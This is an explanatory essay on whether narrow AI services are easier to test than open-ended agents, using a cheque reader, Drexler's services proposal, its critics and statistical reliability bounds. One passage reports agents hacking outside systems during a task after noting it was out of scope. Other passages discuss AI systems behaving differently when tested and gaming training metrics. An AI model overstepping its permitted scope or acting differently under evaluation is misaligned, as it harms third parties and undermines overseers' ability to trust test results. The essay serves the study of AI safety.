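# Testability and Predictability of AI Systems with Narrow Tasks

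## What do "narrow", "testable" and "predictable" mean for an AI system?

An AI system with a narrow task does one well-defined job, such as filtering spam or reading the amount on a bank cheque. Many proposals for safer AI rest on the claim that engineers can test such a system thoroughly on the kind of input it will meet, and can then expect it to behave in use as it did in testing. According to these proposals, nobody can do the same for an *open-ended agent*, a system that pursues a goal through many self-chosen steps in an environment whose inputs nobody has fixed in advance. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general-purpose AI should consist of many task-focused systems instead of one such agent.

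Whether the claim is true depends on what its words mean, and their meanings are unclear. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a notice on military AI from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. "Narrow" is no clearer. A working example helps to clarify both words.

### The cheque reader and its failure rate

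A bank that receives a paper cheque has to turn the written amount into a number. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that does this with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes more from parameters adjusted on examples than from rules a programmer wrote. NCR Corporation built the system into its cheque-reading machines, and several American banks had used it since June 1996. It read millions of cheques a day according to the paper's abstract, but millions a month according to its introduction.

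The software first finds the zones of the image that might hold the amount. The date and the cheque number make this harder because they are also strings of digits. The software then cuts the ink into candidate characters, scores each one against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class, and chooses the best-scoring string that forms a valid amount. If its confidence in that string is below a threshold, it rejects the cheque and a clerk reads it.

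This makes the cheque reader a *service*. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The cheque reader takes one image and returns one amount or one rejection, which completes the task.

Testing a service requires a *specification*, a statement of what counts as a correct output. The obvious specification for the cheque reader, "the amount that the customer wrote", can be ambiguous because a cheque carries its amount twice, in figures and in words. The system of LeCun and colleagues read only the figures. If a customer writes 150 in figures and "one hundred and fifteen" in words, the system may read the figures perfectly and still give the bank the wrong amount.

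A system's measured failure rate also depends on how its specification treats rejections. On 646 business cheques that the software had sorted as machine-printed, LeCun and colleagues report 82% correct readings, 1% errors and 17% rejections. The failure rate is 1% if wrong amounts are counted per cheque submitted, and 1.2% (1 in 83) if they are counted per cheque answered. It is 18% if a bank also counts each rejection as a failure because a clerk must step in.

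The *failure rate*, then, is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from a stated *input distribution*: the inputs it can meet, together with how often each kind turns up. If $f$ is the system, $S$ the specification and $D$ the distribution, the failure rate is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) \text{ violates } S\,].$$

The failure rate depends on $D$ as much as on $f$. Machine-printed business cheques are easy to read, but the amount can be almost anywhere on them. Personal cheques have the amount in a standard place but are much harder to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheque-reading software gets 1% of business cheques wrong and 3% of personal ones. With the same software, a bank with 80% business cheques would see a failure rate of 1.4%, and a bank with 80% personal cheques would see 2.6%. Commercial software handles more variety than this. *Industrial bank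 check processing*, which describes a product called the A2iA CheckReader, lists cursive, hand-printed and machine-printed amounts, in figures or in phrases, from English- and French-speaking countries.

A failure rate describes the *average case*, which is performance across inputs weighted by how common they are. The *worst case* is performance on the most damaging input that could occur, however rare. If $L(x)$ is the system's loss on input $x$, the average case is the expected value of $L$ under $D$ and the worst case is the maximum of $L$ over every possible input. For example, two cheque readers can both misread 1% of cheques, but one's errors are always a few cents while the other sometimes reads 10 dollars as 10,000. An image that triggers the larger mistake might turn up only once in ten years of ordinary post, so it would barely change the average, but it would still be the worst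 case.

Sampling is a poor way to find such an image. A black-and-white scan of 100 by 100 pixels can take $2^{10{,}000}$ forms, and a neural network may not treat similar images alike. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output.

### A task can be narrow in one sense and broad in another

People call a system narrow because it takes few kinds of input, has few possible outputs, or has a clear criterion of success. The cheque reader is fairly narrow in all three senses. Its inputs are all pictures of cheques. Its outputs are amounts, and although there are about 100 million amounts below a million dollars, anyone can list them in advance. A clerk can usually tell whether an answer is right by looking at the cheque.

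Other systems pull these properties apart:

- A spam filter has two possible outputs, but its input is any message that anybody might send, in any language.
- A service that writes product descriptions from a short form has tightly limited inputs. Its outputs are open-ended, and two editors may disagree about whether a given description is good.
- A program that proves mathematical theorems has a very sharp criterion of success, since a separate program can check each proof line by line. The theorems and the proofs are both unlimited.

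A system can have a single task and still be broad in its inputs, outputs, criterion of success and knowledge. Translation, which Drexler uses as the example of a safe service, is one task in which the system receives text, returns text, and the episode ends. But the inputs include nearly anything a person can write, the outputs are just as varied, and a sentence can have many acceptable translations. Drexler adds that a translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, philosophy, geophysics and other subjects.

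The definition of a service sets bounds on results, resources and time, but not on the variety of inputs. Knowing that a system does only one thing is therefore weak evidence about how hard it will be to test. A tester needs to know which kind of narrowness the system has.

### A test score needs fresh inputs from the same distribution

A system is *testable* to the extent that engineers can obtain inputs like those it will face, run it on them, and score the outputs against a specification. The inputs must also be new to the system.

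A cheque reader could be nothing more than a table that stores every image from its training set, the examples its makers used to build it, next to the right amount. It would score 100% on those images and have no answer for any other cheque. A neural network is not a lookup table, but one with enough parameters can come close to memorising its examples, so its score on the training set doesn't show whether it can read new cheques. For this reason, LeCun and colleagues call performance on the training set "of little interest". They care about the error rate in the field, which they estimate on a *held-out test set* of examples that the makers kept out of training.

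They also give an approximate rule for how far the two scores differ:

$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} \approx k\,(h/P)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P$ is the number of training examples, $h$ measures the system's capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and $k$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 0.5$, quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap. Raising the capacity lowers the training error but widens the gap, so an excellent training score may simply reflect high capacity.

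Holding out examples for testing takes more care than splitting a collection in two. If one customer's cheques appear in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures how well the system has learned that customer's handwriting. In a separate experiment, on handwriting entered with a pen on a computer, LeCun and colleagues avoided this problem by using different writers for training and testing. An engineer who tries fifty settings of the rejection threshold on the test set and keeps the best has partly fitted the system to that set, so the winning score is probably too high. Tuning on one set of examples and taking the final score on another, untouched set avoids this.

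Even a perfectly clean test set supports a prediction only with the help of an assumption. Suppose that testers draw $n$ cheques from a distribution $D_{\text{test}}$ and count $k$ failures. The fraction $k/n$ estimates the failure rate under $D_{\text{test}}$. It estimates the failure rate in use only if the cheques that arrive later come from the same distribution, that is, if

$$D_{\text{test}} = D_{\text{use}}.$$

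The draws should be independent as well. Five hundred cheques from one company's chequebook are closer to a single observation than to five hundred.

Every test score relies on this *same-distribution assumption*, usually without anyone stating it. When LeCun and colleagues write that their system crossed the banks' threshold of economic viability (at least half of all cheques read, with less than 1% error) on "representative mixtures" of business and personal cheques, the word "representative" expresses the assumption. Their result on 646 machine-printed cheques supports predictions about other machine-printed business cheques but not about handwritten ones. Any difference between the inputs in training and testing and those in use is called *distribution shift*. The test score can't reveal such a shift, because $k/n$ is the same whether or not the later cheques resemble the tested ones.

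### "Predictable" can describe an output, a rate or a person's foresight

Ordinary users mean several things by "predictable". *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers what it means to feel that you can predict an AI system, and split the idea into three overlapping facets because their answers varied. Slightly different distinctions are useful for testing.

Engineers often call a system predictable if the same input always gives the same output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack this property even when their operators try to enforce it. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times through a large open model set to always pick the most probable next word fragment. The runs produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first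 102 fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server groups the requests of many users into batches, whose size varies with how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. When He made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the model down, and in a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42.

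Testers need repeatability to reproduce failures, but a repeatable system can still be wrong, as with a cheque reader that returns "100 dollars" for every cheque.

A bank manager who calls a system predictable is more likely to mean that its failure rate in use will match its failure rate in testing. At the rates LeCun and colleagues measured, a million cheques would produce about 10,000 misreadings and 170,000 rejections. The manager can use those figures to hire clerks and set money aside without knowing which cheques will go wrong. A held-out test set can provide this kind of predictability, but only if the same-distribution assumption holds. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* uses "reliability" for how often a system fails, and reserves "predictability" for how the system will perform in a particular circumstance.

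That narrower usage is close to the remaining meaning of "predictable", that a person can say in advance what the system will do. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and applies it to mistakes as well as correct results. The cheque reader that always returns "100 dollars" is completely predictable in this sense, but its failure rate would jump if customers began to write different amounts. The real cheque reader, by contrast, may have a steady failure rate for years while nobody can say how it will read a particular smudged 7.

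Research on AI agents also uses "predictability" for another property. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it as a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) equates it with calibration, which concerns whether the system is correct when it is confident. "Calibration" is a better name for this property, and the cheque reader depends on it. If the reader's confidence scores were unrelated to its errors, a stricter threshold would send more cheques to the clerks without making misreadings less common among the rest.

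Predictability also comes in degrees. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives formal definitions for an observer who has watched a system in one setting and must infer what it will do in a changed one. Behaviour is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one. The cheque reader's design allows a similar kind of prediction. Its software discards any string that is not a valid amount or a rejection, so a clerk can rule out all other outputs even for a smudge she cannot read herself, though she cannot rule out a valid amount that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

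## Why should a narrow task make an AI system easier to test?

Drexler bases his case for narrow systems on design limits like the one restricting the cheque reader to valid amounts and rejections. He compares two ways of building AI that could together do any task. In *comprehensive AI services*, developers build, test and combine many services, including services that build new ones. The alternative is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

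Developers of an AI service design, test and release it, then upgrade it after hearing from users, so they can test each new version before anyone relies on it. An agent that rewrites itself changes without this testing, so within days it may be a different system from the one that passed the original test.

### How limits on a system help its testers

Drexler briefly argues that when a system consists of identifiable parts, engineers can test the parts as well as the whole, and can reuse a part that has already proved stable, such as a vision or motion-planning component. He calls these familiar features of product development.

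Drexler adds a less familiar point about deception. If testers examine in isolation a component that predicts whether people would approve of a plan, a wrong prediction is simply an error. But if the same ability is part of an agent that wants its plans approved, testers have to work out whether a wrong prediction is an error or a lie. He calls this the "ambiguities" that come with agent-level goals.

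Most of his supporting argument concerns limits that developers can impose from outside, without understanding the system's internal workings. He lists six:

- restricting the information that the system receives;
- shrinking the system, by training a small model to imitate a larger one, so that it can hold less;
- restoring a saved copy, so that it keeps nothing from earlier work;
- training it only on material for its task;
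- combining specialists when a task is complex;
- optimising it hard for its task, with a charge for the resources it uses.

The restriction on information is the firmest of these. If a fact is absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, and the system cannot infer it from those inputs, its outputs will not contain it. A cheque reader that has never received account balances cannot reveal one. The same limit applies to a chain of components, since no component can pass on information it lacks, however it encodes its messages.

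Drexler argues that whether strong optimisation is dangerous depends on the objective, and that it can even remove abilities a system doesn't need. This argument is more surprising, because writers on AI risk often treat strong optimisation as the source of the danger. A car optimised for racing can't carry a load of passengers. Similarly, if developers penalise a system for the computation it uses, any ability that doesn't help with the task lowers its score, so optimisation will tend to remove that ability. The penalty need not match the market price of computing, since developers can raise it on purpose to shape the system. Drexler adds that the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and must penalise side effects as well as resource use.

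The vehicle analogy is weaker than the point about information, because anyone can see that a bus is not a race car, but a neural network's spare abilities aren't visible from outside. Optimising for translation would also leave in place the broad knowledge that helps a translator. How much unwanted ability would remain with it has to be measured.

He expects testing before release to catch common errors but not everything, and relies on updates to deal with rare ones. If a thousand machines run the same cheque-reading software, and its makers correct each error as soon as one machine encounters it, then a given machine has about one chance in a thousand of being the first to encounter that error. This works well for misread cheques but badly where the first error is already a disaster, a possibility that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised when he summarised the report on LessWrong.

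Drexler also wants independent systems to check one another through competing proposals, outside review and exercises in which one team attacks what another has built. These checks are less reliable when the systems are less independent, since two cheque readers trained on the same images may well misread the same smudge.

### The argument as five premises

Drexler doesn't set out his case as a formal argument. Rebuilt as one, it needs five premises:

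1. Testers can sample inputs like those that the system will meet in use.
2. They can score the outputs as successes or failures.
3. The system stays fixed after testing.
4. The system has no reason to behave differently when someone is testing it.
5. Testers can check its parts separately.

Sampling and scoring only estimate how often the system fails on this kind of input on the day of the test. To predict how often it will fail on next month's cheques, the bank also needs the system to stay fixed and to behave in tests as it does elsewhere. Checking the parts separately supports a different conclusion, that engineers can find the source of a failure and reuse a good component in another product.

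Why a system must stay fixed is easiest to see by adding a memory. A system without one computes $y = f(x)$, so the same cheque gets the same treatment whenever it arrives. A system with a memory computes

$$y = f(x, m),$$

where $m$ is whatever it has stored so far. Suppose that it stores a single yes-or-no fact about each of the last 20 inputs. Then $m$ can take $2^{20}$ values, or about a million, and a test that always starts with an empty memory covers one of them. The testers now need a representative sample of memories as well as of cheques, and the system's own past behaviour may help to determine which memories turn up.

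To behave differently under test, a system needs both a motive and a way to recognise the test. The motive would be a goal that the test result affects, such as getting released. Drexler argues that a service has no such goal. He notes that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and argues that this would hold at any level of intelligence. To recognise a test, the system would need some cue, and limiting the information it receives helps keep such cues out. A cheque reader, for example, sees only one image. But if every test cheque carried the word "specimen", the image would contain the cue. If a system has both a motive and a cue, more testing doesn't help, because each new test only shows how it behaves in tests.

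Testing each stage of a system separately can take far fewer checks than testing every combination of difficulties. If each of the cheque reader's three stages (finding, cutting and recognising) faced 100 kinds of difficulty, testers could cover the stages one at a time with 300 checks, whereas covering all the combinations would take $100^3$, or a million. This works only if difficulties in one stage don't create new ones in the next. Whether testing the parts is enough to test the whole system is a separate question.

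None of the five premises mentions a narrow task, but Drexler argues that narrow tasks tend to make them true. A translator is an exception because its inputs are so varied. Drexler supports his thesis with engineering practice and general arguments about information and cost. He offers no experiment comparing how well tests predicted a service's behaviour and an agent's.

### Systems that learn or plan during use

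Shah objected that Drexler had not addressed systems that keep learning or planning after release. Drexler separates learning from competence. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts a system according to rewards, but engineers can switch the algorithm off and run the finished system, which keeps doing what it learned to do. Shah agreed that this describes many systems but pointed out that some have learned how to learn, and that developers continue to train others while people use them. Even a system with frozen parameters can write notes to external memory and use them to plan.

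External memory is the hardest case for the assumption that a system stays fixed, because the system can learn without any change to its software. It also gives testers less reason to expect that they would see a dangerous skill develop through clumsy early attempts. A system that can read and take notes might study a subject and act on it only once it had a good plan.

Planning alone weakens the argument less. A reader of Shah's summary gave the example of Google Maps, which searches for a new route on each request and can plan only around obstacles that its map can represent. Testers can sample journeys and check the routes. Testing becomes harder when a planner also carries something over from one job to the next, or can act outside its map. Drexler's saved copies would solve the first problem, since developers can restore the original system after every job. The objection is therefore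 partly about incentives, because a system that remembers its earlier work is often more useful than one that doesn't.

The discussion under Shah's summary also produced good counterexamples to the premises about sampling and scoring. Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, asked how to build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to train on, and they may be a poor guide to technologies that don't exist yet. Testers would lack a test set for the same reason. Shah replied that he couldn't explain how to build such a service, and that he was relying on the general trend of AI handling more complex tasks over time.

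Dai's other example was a service that writes a plan to cure cancer. It fits the definition of a service because it takes one request, uses limited resources and returns one document. Dai asked why that would stop it from producing a plan that involves human extinction. Shah answered that the danger would then be in the plan, where people can look for it, but admitted that he couldn't really say why this felt easier to deal with. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, thought that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal and would want people to divide it into narrower ones. McCluskey's reading seems right, and it matters for testing because limits on time and resources don't make an output easy to score. A flaw in a cancer plan might show only after someone had carried it out.

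### Will developers keep the parts separate?

Shah's other objection was that the best-performing systems may not have separate parts. In *end-to-end training*, engineers train one network to go from raw input to final output, instead of building a stage for each step. Shah saw the success of this approach as the main lesson of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He argued that end-to-end systems had already overtaken structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to come first, and a single integrated agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

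Drexler argued that end-to-end training suits one task with one measure of success, whereas general ability consists of many tasks with different measures. A system that both drives and makes witty conversation would do better with separate resources for each. Separate components can also learn from a wider range of experience. Children rarely chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a network trained only on driving may miss behaviour that a broader model of people would include.

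The two positions are closer than they look, because Shah's claim is about performance at a given task, and he granted that a structured system would cope better with conditions unlike those it was trained on. If both are right, the integrated system scores higher on the test set, but the structured one loses less performance when conditions change. A developer who chooses by test score will therefore choose the integrated system.

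Many real systems fall between the two designs. A commenter imagined one language model that serves several text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation service, and is improved using the errors from each. Shah worried that the shared part would become harder for people to interpret. It would also be harder to test, because an update meant to improve the keyboard would also change the translator, and the translator's old test results would no longer apply. LeCun and colleagues did something similar on a small scale in 1998, when they adjusted their character recogniser using the errors of the whole cheque reader.

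Richard Ngo, who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. One of his examples of the second problem was writing the essay itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on wide background knowledge, and revise that impression as he went. He couldn't see how separate services would divide that work.

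Ngo also saw that Drexler's argument needs every service to do a specific, known task. If any useful computation counted, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and nobody would call the combination safe for that reason. Testers can judge whether a component passes or fails only if they know what it is for, so a network might divide neatly into modules that they still can't score.

Even good modules need something to choose and combine them. Ngo thought that a service trained to do this for arbitrary tasks would need broad knowledge, strong planning and perhaps very long periods of work, which would make it look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. He guessed that Drexler would divide this service into bounded ones as well, and that the two of them would then disagree about how competitive the result could be. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe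 agents, and warns that services working together could develop agent-like behaviour no one intended.

Neither critic rejected the proposal entirely. Ngo expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system existed, and thought services were significantly less likely than such a system to cause an existential catastrophe. Ngo's main doubts, like Shah's about end-to-end training, concern whether developers will keep building systems with the properties that make testing work. Shah's point about memory and learning would apply even if developers wanted to keep those properties. Since 2019, general language models have taken over many tasks that once had their own systems, and Drexler revised his model in 2023 with them in mind.

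### The claim in 2026

Accidents with AI agents have revived the case for narrow applications. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, made it in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026). He starts from incidents, including one at the AI model host Hugging Face, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems. One of OpenAI's agents noted in its reasoning log that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic attributed its agents' breaches partly to a willingness to take "harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

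Acemoglu thinks the problem comes from training. Developers use reinforcement learning to make one general model better at coding, then legal work, then mathematics, and each round adjusts the whole model's parameters. He suggests that the model learns to score well on each metric in ways that distort its behaviour elsewhere. He would simplify the metrics so that they are harder to game, and build applications for single domains with metrics calibrated to each. He argues that if a model is optimised for legal work and does nothing else, learning to score well on that work shouldn't cause wider problems.

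The incidents are evidence that agents can pursue a score by unacceptable means, but they are much weaker evidence for narrow tasks as the remedy. Acemoglu calls his explanation a suspicion and says that the models' complexity makes it impossible to be sure. He doesn't compare general models with domain-specific ones. The agents at Hugging Face already had a task to complete but lacked an effective limit on the means they could use. That fits Drexler's definition of a service, which has bounded resources as well as a single job, better than it fits a call for narrow tasks alone.

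His remedy would also do more to limit damage than to prevent failure. A legal model that learned to game its metric would still give bad legal advice, though it might do no harm elsewhere. In the version he considers more realistic, a domain-specific application uses only some of a general model's abilities. Drexler's argument that a system lacks whatever its training left out doesn't apply to that design, because the model still has the other abilities and the application only restricts their use.

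### What the evidence has to test

Drexler reasons from engineering, Shah from the record of deep learning, Ngo from human intelligence and his own work, and Acemoglu from recent accidents. Their arguments identify the premises without measuring how often they hold, and each premise needs a different kind of evidence:

- For sampling, the comparison is between a system's score on its test set and its score in use. Testers also need to know how large a sample must be before it says anything about rare failures, and what happens when an attacker chooses the inputs.
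- Scoring needs cases where the system is better at the task than the people who judge it.
- To check that a system stays fixed, testers can compare a fresh copy with one that has been running for months.
- Whether a system behaves differently under test depends on the cues it receives, so testers can vary the cues and watch for a change.
- For separate checks, the failure rate of the whole has to match what the failure rates of the parts would lead an engineer to expect.

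All five comparisons apply to both narrow systems and open-ended agents. Drexler's thesis predicts that the narrow systems will do better on them.

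## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

Suppose a bank tests its cheque reader on 10,000 cheques drawn independently from the post it will receive, and finds no wrong amounts. (Rejections don't count as failures here.) The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A system that misreads one cheque in 50,000 on average would pass the same test about 82% of the time.

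### The rule of three

If the system fails on each cheque with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent cheques all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find out how high $p$ could plausibly be, testers look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$. So

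$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, if a system passes $n$ tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. This *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at that confidence level, given the results. The bank's system read 10,000 cheques without an error, so its bound is 0.03%. At a million cheques a day, that would allow up to 300 misreadings a day, though the true number may be far lower.

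The 95% describes the method rather than this cheque reader. Whatever a system's true failure rate, testers who use the rule will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

Real tests usually turn up a few failures. If testers see $k$ of them, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which they would see $k$ or fewer only 5% of the time:

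$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With $k = 0$ this is the earlier equation again. The same reasoning from the other side, asking when $k$ or *more* failures would be surprising, gives a lower bound. The two bounds together form the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, and a 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For the upper bound alone, at 95% confidence and for small failure rates, the numbers are:

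| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The 1998 cheque reader misread 1% of 646 business cheques, or about six. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that error rate runs from 0.3% to 2.0%, so the test was too small to show that the system met the banks' 1% limit, even on machine-printed cheques.

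### A narrow task doesn't reduce the number of tests

These formulas don't depend on the breadth of the task or the number of possible inputs. A cheque reader, a spam filter and a translator each need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a thousand. A random sample of 3,000 cheques supports the same bound whether there are a million possible cheque images or $2^{10{,}000}$.

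The number of tests depends on how rare failures have to be, which depends on how often people use the system and how much harm a failure does. A bank that processes a million cheques a day needs three million tests without an error to show that it should expect fewer than one misreading a day. Someone also has to find the right answer for each cheque, which would take a clerk about 8,300 hours at ten seconds per cheque. A clerk who makes one mistake in 10,000 would add about 300 errors, which the bank would have to separate from the machine's.

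A narrow task makes the formula's conditions easier to meet, because 3,000 tests can be independent draws from the inputs the system will receive. The bank can take its sample from last month's post, each test takes only a moment, and a clerk can score it. It is much harder to define a random draw for a system that works on anything its users think of.

### Aircraft, reactors and cars

For some systems the required failure rate is so low that nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate it, however narrow the task. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft control, where a typical requirement is a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to one failure in about $10^{10}$ hours, so a single copy of the system would have to run for 1,141,550 years before testers could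 expect to see it fail once. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as much testing, with no failures.

Flight control is a narrow task with a precise specification, but its software handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 over ten hours. The failure rate per input therefore has to be below $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

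Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that escapes this arithmetic. If a system receives $K$ inputs an hour over a mission of $t$ hours, if testers need a time $R$ to run one input, and if the permitted failure probability for the mission is $P$, the expected test time is about

$$\frac{R\,K\,t}{P}.$$

With $R$ fixed at a tenth of a second, a system needs 1.14 million years of testing if it receives ten inputs a second, 1.32 years if it receives one a day, and 16 days if it receives one a month. Butler and Finelli considered these figures optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and testers must also judge every answer. The exception is of little use for the real-time controllers they had in mind, but it is more promising for a service that people consult rarely and that can run quickly.

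The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has to act only when something goes wrong in the plant, so its requirement is a probability of failure per demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that showing a rate below one in a thousand with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing one below one in ten thousand takes about 46,000. Testers can simulate that many, and engineers ran a statistical test of this kind after the system was licensed. The testing before licensing was intensive but didn't represent the demands of real operation, so it couldn't directly support a claim about the failure rate. Experts combined it with evidence about how the software had been written and an analysis of its code, and agreed on one in a thousand instead of the one in ten thousand originally required.

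Littlewood also reports a result that he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993. If every failure rate is considered equally plausible before the test, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a $t_0/(t_0+t)$ chance of surviving another $t$ hours. Its chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours is therefore only one half. For the bank, 10,000 tests without a misreading give an even chance that the next 10,000 cheques will all be read correctly. At a million cheques a day, those cheques arrive in about 15 minutes.

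Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can show in advance. Some aircraft systems have proved extremely reliable over years of service, but nobody could have shown this by testing them beforehand.

The same arithmetic became a policy question when companies began to develop driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a rate no higher than that at 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance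 falls to about 64 million miles.

The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to *measure* a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, with 95% confidence. That requires about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count is inversely proportional to its square root and $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$. It would take 8.8 billion miles to reach that many, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

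Safer cars are harder to assess because there are fewer failures to count. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show that a car matched human drivers on injuries. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with eleven crashes, two of which caused injuries. Waymo, the project's successor, has since driven far enough for better comparisons. But a low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the two are correlated, and automated cars may crash in ways that break that correlation.

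### An update restarts the count

These calculations assume a fixed system with a constant failure rate. If a developer changes the software after 200 million miles, the results from those miles apply only to the old version.

Littlewood argues that a repair to safety-critical software should not be assumed to improve it, because the program's history before the repair doesn't limit how much worse the repair could make it. His conservative rule is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change.

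The benefit of a late repair is also small. Littlewood cites IBM data from 1984 in which about a third of the faults in large systems would each appear about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing tends to find the common faults first. By the time a system fails only occasionally, each repair removes little of the remaining risk, but a bad repair is as likely as before.

Engineers have tried to avoid the restart by fitting a trend to the whole series of repairs and extrapolating it, a method called *reliability growth modelling*. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They calculated that if the trend continued at the same pace until the program met the aircraft requirement, testers would have to find and remove 23 bugs, and would wait about 340,000 years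 for the last one to appear.

Restarting the count is much quicker for a cheque reader than for a driverless car. The bank can keep a large set of labelled cheques, run every new version on it in a few minutes, and apply the rule of three to the result. This is valid as long as the cheques are held out from development. If engineers retrain the network on the ones it misread, the bank needs a new set. A new version of a driverless car would have to drive the miles again. Developers can replay recordings of old journeys, but if the new version brakes earlier, the recordings don't show how the drivers around it would have reacted.

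This limits Drexler's argument that makers can deal with rare errors by updating a service as users find them. Each correction may help, but the updates also mean that no version stays in use long enough to build up much evidence. High volume partly makes up for this. A bank that updates its software once a month could still process 30 million cheques between updates, enough to show a failure rate below one in ten million, provided that the software misread none and somebody would have noticed if it had.

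### Starting from what engineers already know

If direct testing would take too long, testers can learn more from each test by making an additional assumption. A common approach is simulation, which can replace a year of operation with a day of computing. It assumes that the simulated inputs occur as often as the real ones and affect the system in the same way. Littlewood notes that the aircraft and nuclear industries have long been able to simulate operation accurately. The assumption is less safe for a system that interacts with the public, because the simulator's makers have to think of unusual inputs before anyone can test them.

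Another approach is to use what engineers believe about a system before they test it. Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats a car as an unknown. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor describes redoing the calculation to find how much failure-free driving adds to the claims a developer could already make. The contributor considers this more realistic, since nobody would develop a car without "abundant precautions".

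*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a careful way to do this. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure, from the design of a cheque reader, that it fails on at most one cheque in 10,000. They have no idea how bad it is otherwise. They want to show that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. To be conservative, they assume the least helpful facts that fit their 90%. If the reader is good, it fails at exactly one in 10,000. If it is bad, it fails at just over one in 1,000, because a system that barely misses the target is the bad system most likely to pass the tests. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the reader meets the target is at least

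$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-4})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-4})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-3})^n}.$$

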